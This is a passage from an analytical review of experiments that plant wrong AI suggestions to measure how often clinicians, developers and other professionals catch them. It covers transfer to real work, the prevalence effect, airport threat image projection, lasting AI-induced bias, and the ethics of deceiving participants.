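Researchers could measure the relationship directly by combining a degraded arm with planted errors. They might show one group of radiologists 100 films with 2% of the labels wrong and another group the same films with 30% wrong. Both groups would then read the same test films, each labeled correctly for some readers and incorrectly for others, while a third group read them without labels. This would give values of G and L for each error rate on identical cases. The test set would need to be short, because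 a group used to 2% errors would soon notice if half of the new labels were wrong.

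## Whether the results carry over to real work

A hospital can use a measured loss from wrong advice (L) only if its staff would respond to an AI's own mistakes much as participants respond to planted ones. There are reasonable grounds for doubt, because AI errors at work are usually rarer than planted ones, look different and occur in particular kinds of case. Hospital staff are also treating real patients and may have used the tool for months. Some of these differences make experiments overstate the harm from wrong advice, and others make them understate it.

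### How often the advice is wrong

Radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment saw wrong suggestions on 30% of the test cases, and readers in Taib's experiment saw them on 47%. In the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT's advice, half the recommendations given to one group were flawed.

Published error rates for tools in use are mostly lower than those in the experiments. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had physicians check 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. About a third of the drafts had a fault, but only 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies, in real clinical conditions, of software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The software missed about 2% to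 8% of bleeds and raised false alarms on about 4% to 10% of scans without a bleed.

A high error rate exaggerates a tool's total harm, because people have more chances to follow wrong advice. It may also make people more vigilant than they would be at work, so each error does less damage. The evidence for this comes mainly from the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

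Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured the effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were added. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

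| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases recalled | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. The higher criterion means that radiologists needed more evidence to recall a woman when cancer was rare. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases, which might reflect other differences between a clinic and a laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were visible.

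Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to recognise targets did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right. Radiologists seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no prevalence effect even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

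In all these studies the rare targets were cancers or other objects, not AI errors. Someone checking an accurate tool also rarely finds an error, so a similar effect is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In Parasuraman's flight simulator, people were not significantly worse at catching the failures of the more reliable monitor. Rare AI errors can affect only people who use the AI, but when cancers are rare, people miss a larger share of them with or without AI, so the rarity of cancers need not increase L.

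Suppose that 30% of suggestions in an experiment are wrong, and that each wrong one lowers accuracy on that case by 25 percentage points. Suppose also that only 5% are wrong at work, but staff there are less vigilant, so each wrong one lowers accuracy by 35 points. Wrong advice then lowers overall accuracy by 7.5 points in the experiment and by 1.75 points at work. The experiment overstates the total harm more than fourfold but understates the harm from each wrong suggestion.

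### What the errors look like and where they fall

Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The unsafe drug doses in Nagendran's study, for example, were extreme. Inserted bugs were harder to find than natural ones in OpenAI's experiment and easier to fix in the one at Auckland, but the researchers had selected the bugs in different ways. So no single correction can account for the difference between planted and natural errors across studies.

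Researchers who plant crude errors in language model answers probably underestimate the harm of real ones. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these models state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts, and that an answer can be partly correct.

Imaging software often makes errors that people can dismiss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested tools for detecting brain bleeds on 3,902 scans and describes their false alarms as often easy for human readers to reject. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms. Radiologists using the tool made seven errors in total, so they must have rejected at least 36 of its 43 wrong results. An experiment that plants false alarms more plausible than the tool's own could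 make the tool look more harmful than it is.

Some figures on natural errors don't show how often people detect them. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 occasions on which at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists were right on 76 of them. This count leaves out the AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

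Natural errors also tend to cluster on particular cases. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA* found that a clot-detection tool made more mistakes in the small outer vessels of the lung. If radiologists also struggle there, an experiment that puts errors in easier cases will overstate L.

People and AI don't always struggle with the same cases, though. In the study with 43 AI errors, radiologists alone missed 17 cases, the tool missed seven, and radiologists with the tool missed two. Each must have been able to catch most of the cases the other missed. Rainey's radiographers even did better unaided on the X-rays that the AI got wrong. A hospital could check the direction of the bias for its own tool by having staff read a sample of the cases the tool got wrong without AI help.

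### Pressure, experience and suspicion

Radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real. This gives little support to the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake could harm a patient, which would mean that experiments overstate how often people follow wrong advice. Time pressure at work should mean that experiments understate it, because busy staff have less time to check. But there is little direct evidence for this, and interruptions and longer tasks in Lyell's study did not significantly increase the harm from incorrect alerts.

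At work, other people may also catch a mistake. A second radiologist may read the scan, or a pharmacist may question the prescription. Most experiments stop at one person's decision, so they probably overstate how many errors reach patients, even if they measure the decision accurately.

Few studies cover long experience with a tool. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that most measured short-term task performance. Short experiments may miss complacency that builds over months of good advice, as well as any decline in people's own skills. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If skills do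 decline, L may understate the problem, because its baseline is people's current unaided performance rather than what they could once do.

Experience with a poor tool can teach people to ignore it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who had used software that detects brain bleeds. A third said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the software's benefits, and these radiologists were much less willing to trust it when it disagreed with them. An experiment on people new to such a tool could therefore overstate both the harm from its errors and the benefit of its correct advice.

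People who suspect a test probably look harder, which would make experiments understate overreliance. The best evidence comes from covert tests at US airports, in which undercover staff try to carry fake bombs and other threats past security officers. *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, compared tests run by local airport staff with tests run by visiting teams from headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, officers caught more threats when local staff ran the test. One officer told the auditors that colleagues often recognised these tests because the testers kept using the same bag, and at another airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint.

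Local teams also built their own test items, which may have been easier to detect. But *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016) reports a similar gap from an earlier check, in which officers at 40 airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports also plant threats without sending anyone through the checkpoint. In threat image projection, software merges a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb with the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The security officer screens the bag as usual, and the system then reveals that the threat was fictional and records whether the officer found it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports under EU rules, officers who find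 too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

The system shows that an organisation can seed errors in real work for years and know the right answer each time, but also that realistic errors are hard to make. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images from a European airport, where officers found 88% of projected threats. The officers judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through another object, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. Among the bag images, the unrealistic ones tended to be less cluttered, which makes threats easier to find. The 88% may therefore overstate how well officers would find a carefully hidden weapon.

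Covert tests can make screening look much worse. According to an ABC News report cited by Good Morning America, undercover teams got weapons or explosives past US airport screening 95% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the European one, because the teams tested the whole checkpoint, not just X-ray reading. Still, a high score on projected images doesn't show that a checkpoint would stop a real attack.

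Seeding can also change the vigilance it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T, and gave feedback on them, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising significantly more false alarms. In a later experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and the benefit was greater for whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays.

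If the same applies to AI advice, planting wrong drug doses might help doctors notice other wrong doses but not a missing diagnosis. The detection rate measured with planted errors would also be higher than the rate in a hospital that plants none. The benefit of planting errors may be modest, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases in simulated screening did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

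Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check quality. The radiologists in their study had access to computer-aided detection marks, but the researchers did not plant errors in the marks or report what happened when the marks were wrong. A 2024 proposal describes "reliance drills", which would test people at work with deliberately faulty AI advice. No organisation seems to have published results from such a programme among professionals who review AI output.

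### What clinicians did when a deployed AI was wrong

The most detailed evidence from routine care comes from 16 clinics in Kenya. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice. The reviewers judged that 115 of its responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 partly (58% in total). They acted on beneficial advice in only 22% of the cases where the model offered it.

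The 58% figure doesn't measure how often the model misled clinicians. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the model had failed to correct something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by changing nothing, while acting on beneficial advice meant revising a plan. Since clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all consultations, reluctance to revise could explain much of the gap. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how many of the harmful decisions clinicians would have made anyway. Follow-up found that none of the 115 recommendations had harmed a patient.

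People at work also choose when to ask for advice, as the Kenyan clinicians did. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians used the tool in 47% of visits and that some skipped it when they felt confident. Experiments that show advice on every case therefore expose people to more errors than they would meet at work. But the people who do ask may be unsure of the answer and easier to mislead, so each error could cause a larger loss than in an experiment.

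Evidence on AI-written notes is more encouraging, partly because the physician was at the consultation and knows what happened. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to notice.

However, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians entered 143 of 960 software-written notes (14.9%) into the record unchanged. If serious errors were as common in these notes as in the sample that physicians checked, about eight of the 143 would have contained one. The true number could be lower, because physicians have more reason to edit a faulty note. The researchers could not tell whether it was, because they did not match errors with edits.

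*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tracked particular errors. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one fabrication, which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the fabrication, and the least experienced one left it in. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the items missing from the AI drafts 58% of the time, so many of the omissions would have occurred without AI.

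Large trials can show whether a tool helps overall despite its errors. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

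MASAI's overall results are compatible with the experiments in which radiologists missed more cancers when the software failed, since a tool that rarely fails can still help overall. But the results don't show how often MASAI's radiologists overruled the AI when it was wrong.

### Why researchers plant errors anyway

Researchers who plant errors can reply that natural errors are too rare to study efficiently. If an AI's error rate is e, they need about m/e cases to observe m wrong suggestions.

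| Error rate | Cases needed for 100 wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| 40% | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 |

Even 100 wrong suggestions give only a rough estimate of how often people catch errors. If people catch half of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and it is wider if the same few people supply all the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%, for example after training, researchers would need about 90 wrong suggestions in each of two groups. That would take about 4,500 cases per group if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but about 225 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

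Dangerous errors can be even rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a sample of 346 emergency chest X-rays that included four collapsed lungs, and the AI missed one of them. At that rate, researchers would need about 35,000 X-rays to study 100 such misses. In MASAI, more than 50,000 women were screened with AI, but only about 80 of them had a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. Some of those cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram.

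Studies that use natural errors can run short of data even when the total looks large. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. The AI's suggestion differed from their first answer in 499 of these, and in only 16 did they accept its advice and end up wrong. This is a good result for the tool, but 16 cases are too few to show which clinicians or which errors need attention.

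In real work, often nobody knows the right answer. Evans and colleagues needed biopsies to confirm cancers and at least two years of follow-up to establish that other women were healthy. In Kenya, where the right answer depended on reviewers' judgement, a single reviewer flagged ten of the 37 recommendations classed as major safety concerns. Researchers avoid this uncertainty when they change advice they know to be correct.

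An experiment can collect many wrong suggestions without making them common for each participant. A hundred radiologists could each read 50 films, with a wrong AI suggestion on one film, which would produce 100 wrong suggestions at an error rate of 2%. Recruiting so many radiologists would be expensive, and one error each would reveal little about any individual.

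## What the experiments cost participants and other people

Researchers who plant errors can learn from a few hundred cases what might otherwise take thousands. Participants bear part of the burden and, if the work is real, patients, pupils or customers may too.

Deception can wrong people even when it does no other harm. A radiologist who volunteers to evaluate a tool may resent learning that the researchers were really testing the radiologist. Misled participants can lose money if they earn a bonus for right answers, or lose confidence when they learn that they approved a dangerous dose. Researchers can limit these harms fairly easily by leaving the altered cases out of the bonus and telling participants afterwards how many of their colleagues made the same mistakes. In the diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues gave every participant the same starting money for bids, regardless of how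 many failures the participant had watched.

Lasting effects are harder to limit. Participants might go home believing that a wrong treatment is right, keep judging cases the way a biased tool did, or distrust a good tool because a researcher made another one fail. Researchers can refund a lost bonus, but they can't easily check whether a participant still holds a false belief.

### People who kept making the AI's mistakes

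Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop getting its help. Participants looked at images of tissue samples and decided whether each patient had "Lindsay Syndrome", a fictional disease. Each image contained 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the other half a majority of light cells did. Everyone had to pass a practice round first.

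An invented AI labelled each sample positive or negative. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. To build trust, the experimenters did not show any of these ten at the start of the first experiment. In that experiment, 85 psychology students with the AI misjudged an average of 2.21 of the ten, compared with 0.69 for 84 students without it.

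The second experiment, with 199 people online, added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI. In the third, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the experimenters varied which came first. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI then no AI | 35% | 18% |
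| Experiment 2, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the AI raised people's error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on and by 13 after it was turned off. In Experiment 3, the error rate barely fell when the AI was turned off. People who worked alone first followed the bad advice as often as those who had the AI from the start, though Vicente and Matute had expected them to resist it.

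The bias also spread to new cases. The unaided phases included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.91 of the five in the category that matched its bias, compared with 2.15 for people who had not. In Experiment 3, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

Vicente and Matute conclude that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but their participants judged the unaided samples in the same session, straight after using the AI. Some may have been slow to start looking carefully again. The effect also spread to ambiguous samples, which suggests that others had learned a new rule. Only a test days or weeks later could show how long the effect lasts. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot also found, across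 several kinds of task, that people who repeatedly used biased AI became more biased themselves.

#### Would an explanation undo the effect?

Researchers are supposed to debrief participants after most experiments with hidden errors by explaining what they did and correcting any false beliefs. Vicente and Matute did not test people again after telling them which advice was wrong, so their results don't show whether a debriefing would have removed the bias.

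The results suggest that a vague explanation may not be enough. In Experiment 3, 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice. If that share was similar among those who used the AI first, the other 19% can't account for all the errors that group made after the AI was turned off. Even if the 19% had misjudged every relevant sample, that would explain only 19 of the 33 percentage points. So some people must have noticed that the AI made mistakes and still repeated them.

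A participant who hears only that "some of the advice was wrong" may keep a false belief. Researchers could instead go through each altered case, give the right answer and ask the participant to judge a similar one. To find out whether this works, they could debrief a random half of the participants before the unaided phase and the rest after it, then test everyone again some weeks later.

### Warnings about AI error

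*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a follow-up with the same kind of task, tested whether warnings reduce how much of the AI's bias people absorb. In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was about 17%. In the second, 98 people online read only that AI can help to reduce human error, and another 100 also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but did the task without the AI.

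| Misjudged samples of the kind the AI got wrong | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1, told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1, told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, warned | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3, warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3, warned, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

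Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising an AI's errors protects people better than emphasising its accuracy. The first experiment gives little support for this, because the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing about accuracy, but only while the AI was on, and only in the second half of the relevant samples. After the AI was turned off, no groups differed significantly.

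The best evidence that a warning helps comes from the second experiment, in which warned participants made significantly fewer errors across the whole session. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, unwarned participants did worse than people who had never had it, while warned participants did not differ significantly from that group. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning protected people, but the difference between warned and unwarned participants was not significant. A modest benefit is still plausible, because warned participants had a lower error rate after the AI was off in both experiments.

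The experiments can't show whether the warnings made people reject good advice, because the other samples were so easy that people judged most of them correctly whatever the AI recommended. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

In the third experiment, using a faulty AI did not lower people's trust in medical AI. The groups that had used it rated their trust at 6.2 and 6.3 out of 9, compared with 5.8 for the group that had not. In the diagram experiment, by contrast, people who watched more failures bid less to use the tool. One likely reason is that they saw every failure, while Vicente and Matute's participants got no feedback on the AI's advice. People may leave an experiment with an opinion based on an error rate that the researchers chose, so a good debriefing would tell them what is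 known about the accuracy of real tools.

Evidence from real clinics is scarce. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out the model's criteria. If the model had been wrong, they might have learned its mistakes in the same way.

### What invented diseases protect and what they give up

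Vicente and Matute invented the disease, Lindsay Syndrome, as well as the patients and the AI, partly for ethical reasons. Because the disease doesn't exist, a participant who learns a false rule about it can't harm a real patient by applying it. Inventing the disease also ensures that no participant starts with an advantage.

Invented patients with real diseases offer less protection than invented diseases. In the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, the written cases put no patient at risk during the trial, but a doctor who accepted a mistake about a real disease might remember it months later when treating a real patient. Even with an invented disease, people could still pick up a general habit, such as accepting a label without looking at the evidence.

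Because everything in these experiments is invented, they are less realistic. Nobody has years of experience with Lindsay Syndrome, so the experiments can't show whether expertise protects people from wrong AI suggestions. The task is also so easy that a hospital would have little need for AI to do it, although Vicente and Matute point out that employers also use AI to save time and staff costs.

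The stakes are also imaginary. In the 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute expected people to resist the AI more when it missed the disease than when it falsely reported it, because a missed disease can leave a patient untreated. They found no clear difference, perhaps because the participants had no medical training and the patients weren't real, so they didn't consider one mistake worse than the other, although a practising doctor probably would.

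Invented material suits studies of general questions, such as how to word a warning. Studies of professional judgement need real medicine or real code, and the researchers who run them have a greater duty to correct any false information participants may have learned.

### Rules on hiding the errors

The ethics code for American psychologists allows deception only if a study's likely value justifies it and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants can then withdraw their data.

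Delaying the debriefing can harm patients. Researchers who test the staff of one hospital over six months may want to wait until the end to tell participants about the wrong suggestions, so that early participants don't warn their colleagues. Meanwhile, those early participants are treating patients. The delay hardly matters if the error was about an invented disease, but if it was about a real drug, participants need the correction before their next shift.

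The Common Rule, the US policy on human research, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or support (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Some brief, harmless experiments on adults are exempt from its requirements, but if an experiment involves deception about its nature or purpose, participants must agree beforehand that researchers may keep them unaware or mislead them. The committee that advises the US health department on such rules reasoned that an ethics board's review would add little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed in advance (SACHRP, *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention*, 2017).

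An experiment with hidden errors and no such agreement may still be allowed, but an ethics board has to review it and decide whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk. The exemption also covers only experiments that are unlikely to cause significant, lasting harm. Vicente and Matute's findings make it harder to assume that an experiment meets this condition when the planted errors concern real medicine.

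The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for medical research, is more demanding and requires researchers to adequately inform participants about a study's aims and methods. On a strict reading, it would rarely allow medical researchers to hide deliberate AI errors from participants unless the participants at least know that the researchers are withholding something.

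#### Whether the errors need to be secret

In the invented experiment, radiologists read 50 old chest X-rays, ten of which have swapped labels. No patient is waiting for a result, so the main risks fall on the radiologists. Natural errors are rare, which is a good reason to plant some, but that doesn't justify hiding them. The students in Skitka's and Lyell's experiments knew that their tools could be wrong and still followed many of the false prompts, so an ethics board could reasonably ask why the radiologists can't have the same warning.

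The researchers could answer that a warning may change the behaviour they want to measure. In Vicente and Matute's 2026 study, a mild general warning greatly reduced errors in one experiment but barely reduced them in another while the AI was on, so its effect is hard to predict. A consent form that said "we have altered some of the labels" would be a much stronger warning. Radiologists would probably search for the altered labels, and the experiment would measure how many errors they can find when they try, not how many they notice on an ordinary day.

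One compromise is to ask for consent to a deception without describing it. According to guidance from Brown University, researchers should tell participants that they won't explain some parts of the study until it ends. The radiologists would then know that the researchers were withholding something, but not that it concerned the labels.

This consent is weak because people can't weigh a risk they don't know about. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) adds the condition that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Radiologists might well refuse if their employer could see how many errors they missed, so researchers must say beforehand who will see the results. The consent form's wording might also make all participants a little suspicious, or put off people who dislike deception, and either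 would bias the results. Researchers could measure the added suspicion by giving a random half of the participants an ordinary consent form, if the ethics board agreed.

For most laboratory studies, the compromise seems worth a small loss of realism, especially if people can withdraw their data once they know the truth.

### Safeguards in three studies

Anthis and colleagues studied how people respond to failures they can see, so the study needed little secrecy. Participants gave informed consent and were debriefed at the end. The design avoids most problems with deception, but it can't show whether people notice an error that nobody points out.

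Vicente and Matute needed participants to encounter errors that nobody pointed out to them. Their 2023 experiments used invented material, anonymous participation and informed consent, and had approval from their university's ethics board. Their paper doesn't describe a debriefing. This omission is less serious with a fictional disease than it would be with real treatments, but an explanation might still have helped people who left with misplaced trust in medical AI.

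Oh and colleagues took a larger risk in their study of insecure code, because the flaws were real and the participants were professional developers. They told participants they could withdraw at any time but did not reveal that the tools had been tampered with. They had ethics approval, collected little personal information and replaced names with codes. Anonymity mattered because the developers came from companies where the researchers had contacts, and a poor result could have embarrassed someone at work.

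The study also created a risk for strangers. To make the tool realistic, Oh and colleagues published it in Microsoft's public marketplace for add-ons to a popular code editor, where any programmer could find it. They posted a warning against using it, and they ran the server that supplied the suggestions only during the study, so an outsider who installed the tool at any other time would have got no suggestions. During the study, only the warning protected outsiders, so installing the tool privately on the participants' computers would have been safer.

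The developers may have needed more protection, since most of those with an AI tool had accepted some of its insecure code. In an exit interview, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities, which would have made some of them reconsider that code. But the researchers don't say in their discussion of ethics whether they then explained each flaw and showed the secure version. Without that explanation, a developer could have reused the same insecure pattern at work.

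### Planting errors in real work

Airports can add fake weapons to X-rays of real bags because the software reveals each one after the officer responds. Changing the AI's advice about a real patient is riskier because a doctor may act on the altered advice.

A second check before any decision takes effect would reduce the danger but not remove it. Suppose a hospital plants 200 wrong suggestions a year, doctors accept 40% of them and the second check catches 95% of those. Four wrong decisions a year would still reach patients. To keep the check independent, the software should hide the altered advice from the second doctor. It should also hold the decision until the check is complete, which rules out running these experiments in emergencies, where the delay could hurt someone.

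The case for such tests is that unplanned AI errors already reach patients, and a hospital that never tests its staff may not know how many of these errors they catch. If the results led to a better safeguard, it might prevent far more than four wrong decisions. The objection is that the four patients would bear the risk for other people's benefit, probably without agreeing to it, and that the hospital would have caused the errors deliberately. Patients who found out might also stop trusting the hospital's advice.

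For medical images, a hospital could run a much safer test by attaching a wrong AI label to an old case with a known outcome, like the cases that Evans and colleagues added to radiologists' ordinary work. No current patient's care would depend on the answer. The test would still take up staff time, and a radiologist who had just discovered a false label might wrongly dismiss a correct one on the next real scan. But these drawbacks are small compared with the risk of deliberately giving a doctor wrong advice about a current patient. Old cases are less useful when a doctor has to examine or question the patient, so a simulation is the safer substitute in those situations.

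The Common Rule may not cover a hospital that gives its own staff wrong or degraded AI suggestions only to improve its own service, because the rule applies to research, defined as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. That definition also excludes authorised security operations. A hospital could still ask an ethics board to review its plans, get staff to agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, and promise not to discipline staff for their individual results.

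The Common Rule exempts ordinary classroom research only if it is unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn what the course requires. Research using a tutoring system with planted mistakes would probably not meet that condition, because learners did much worse with a faulty chatbot in Li's statistics experiment. A teacher could reduce the harm by correcting every planted mistake before the lesson ended, but pupils who missed the explanation would go on believing the error.

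Experiments that plant errors in a company's customer service are the hardest to justify. Nobody checks a chatbot's answer about refunds before the customer acts on it, and by the time the company sends a correction, the customer may have bought a ticket or missed a deadline. The company can learn much the same thing by paying people to play customers with invented bookings.
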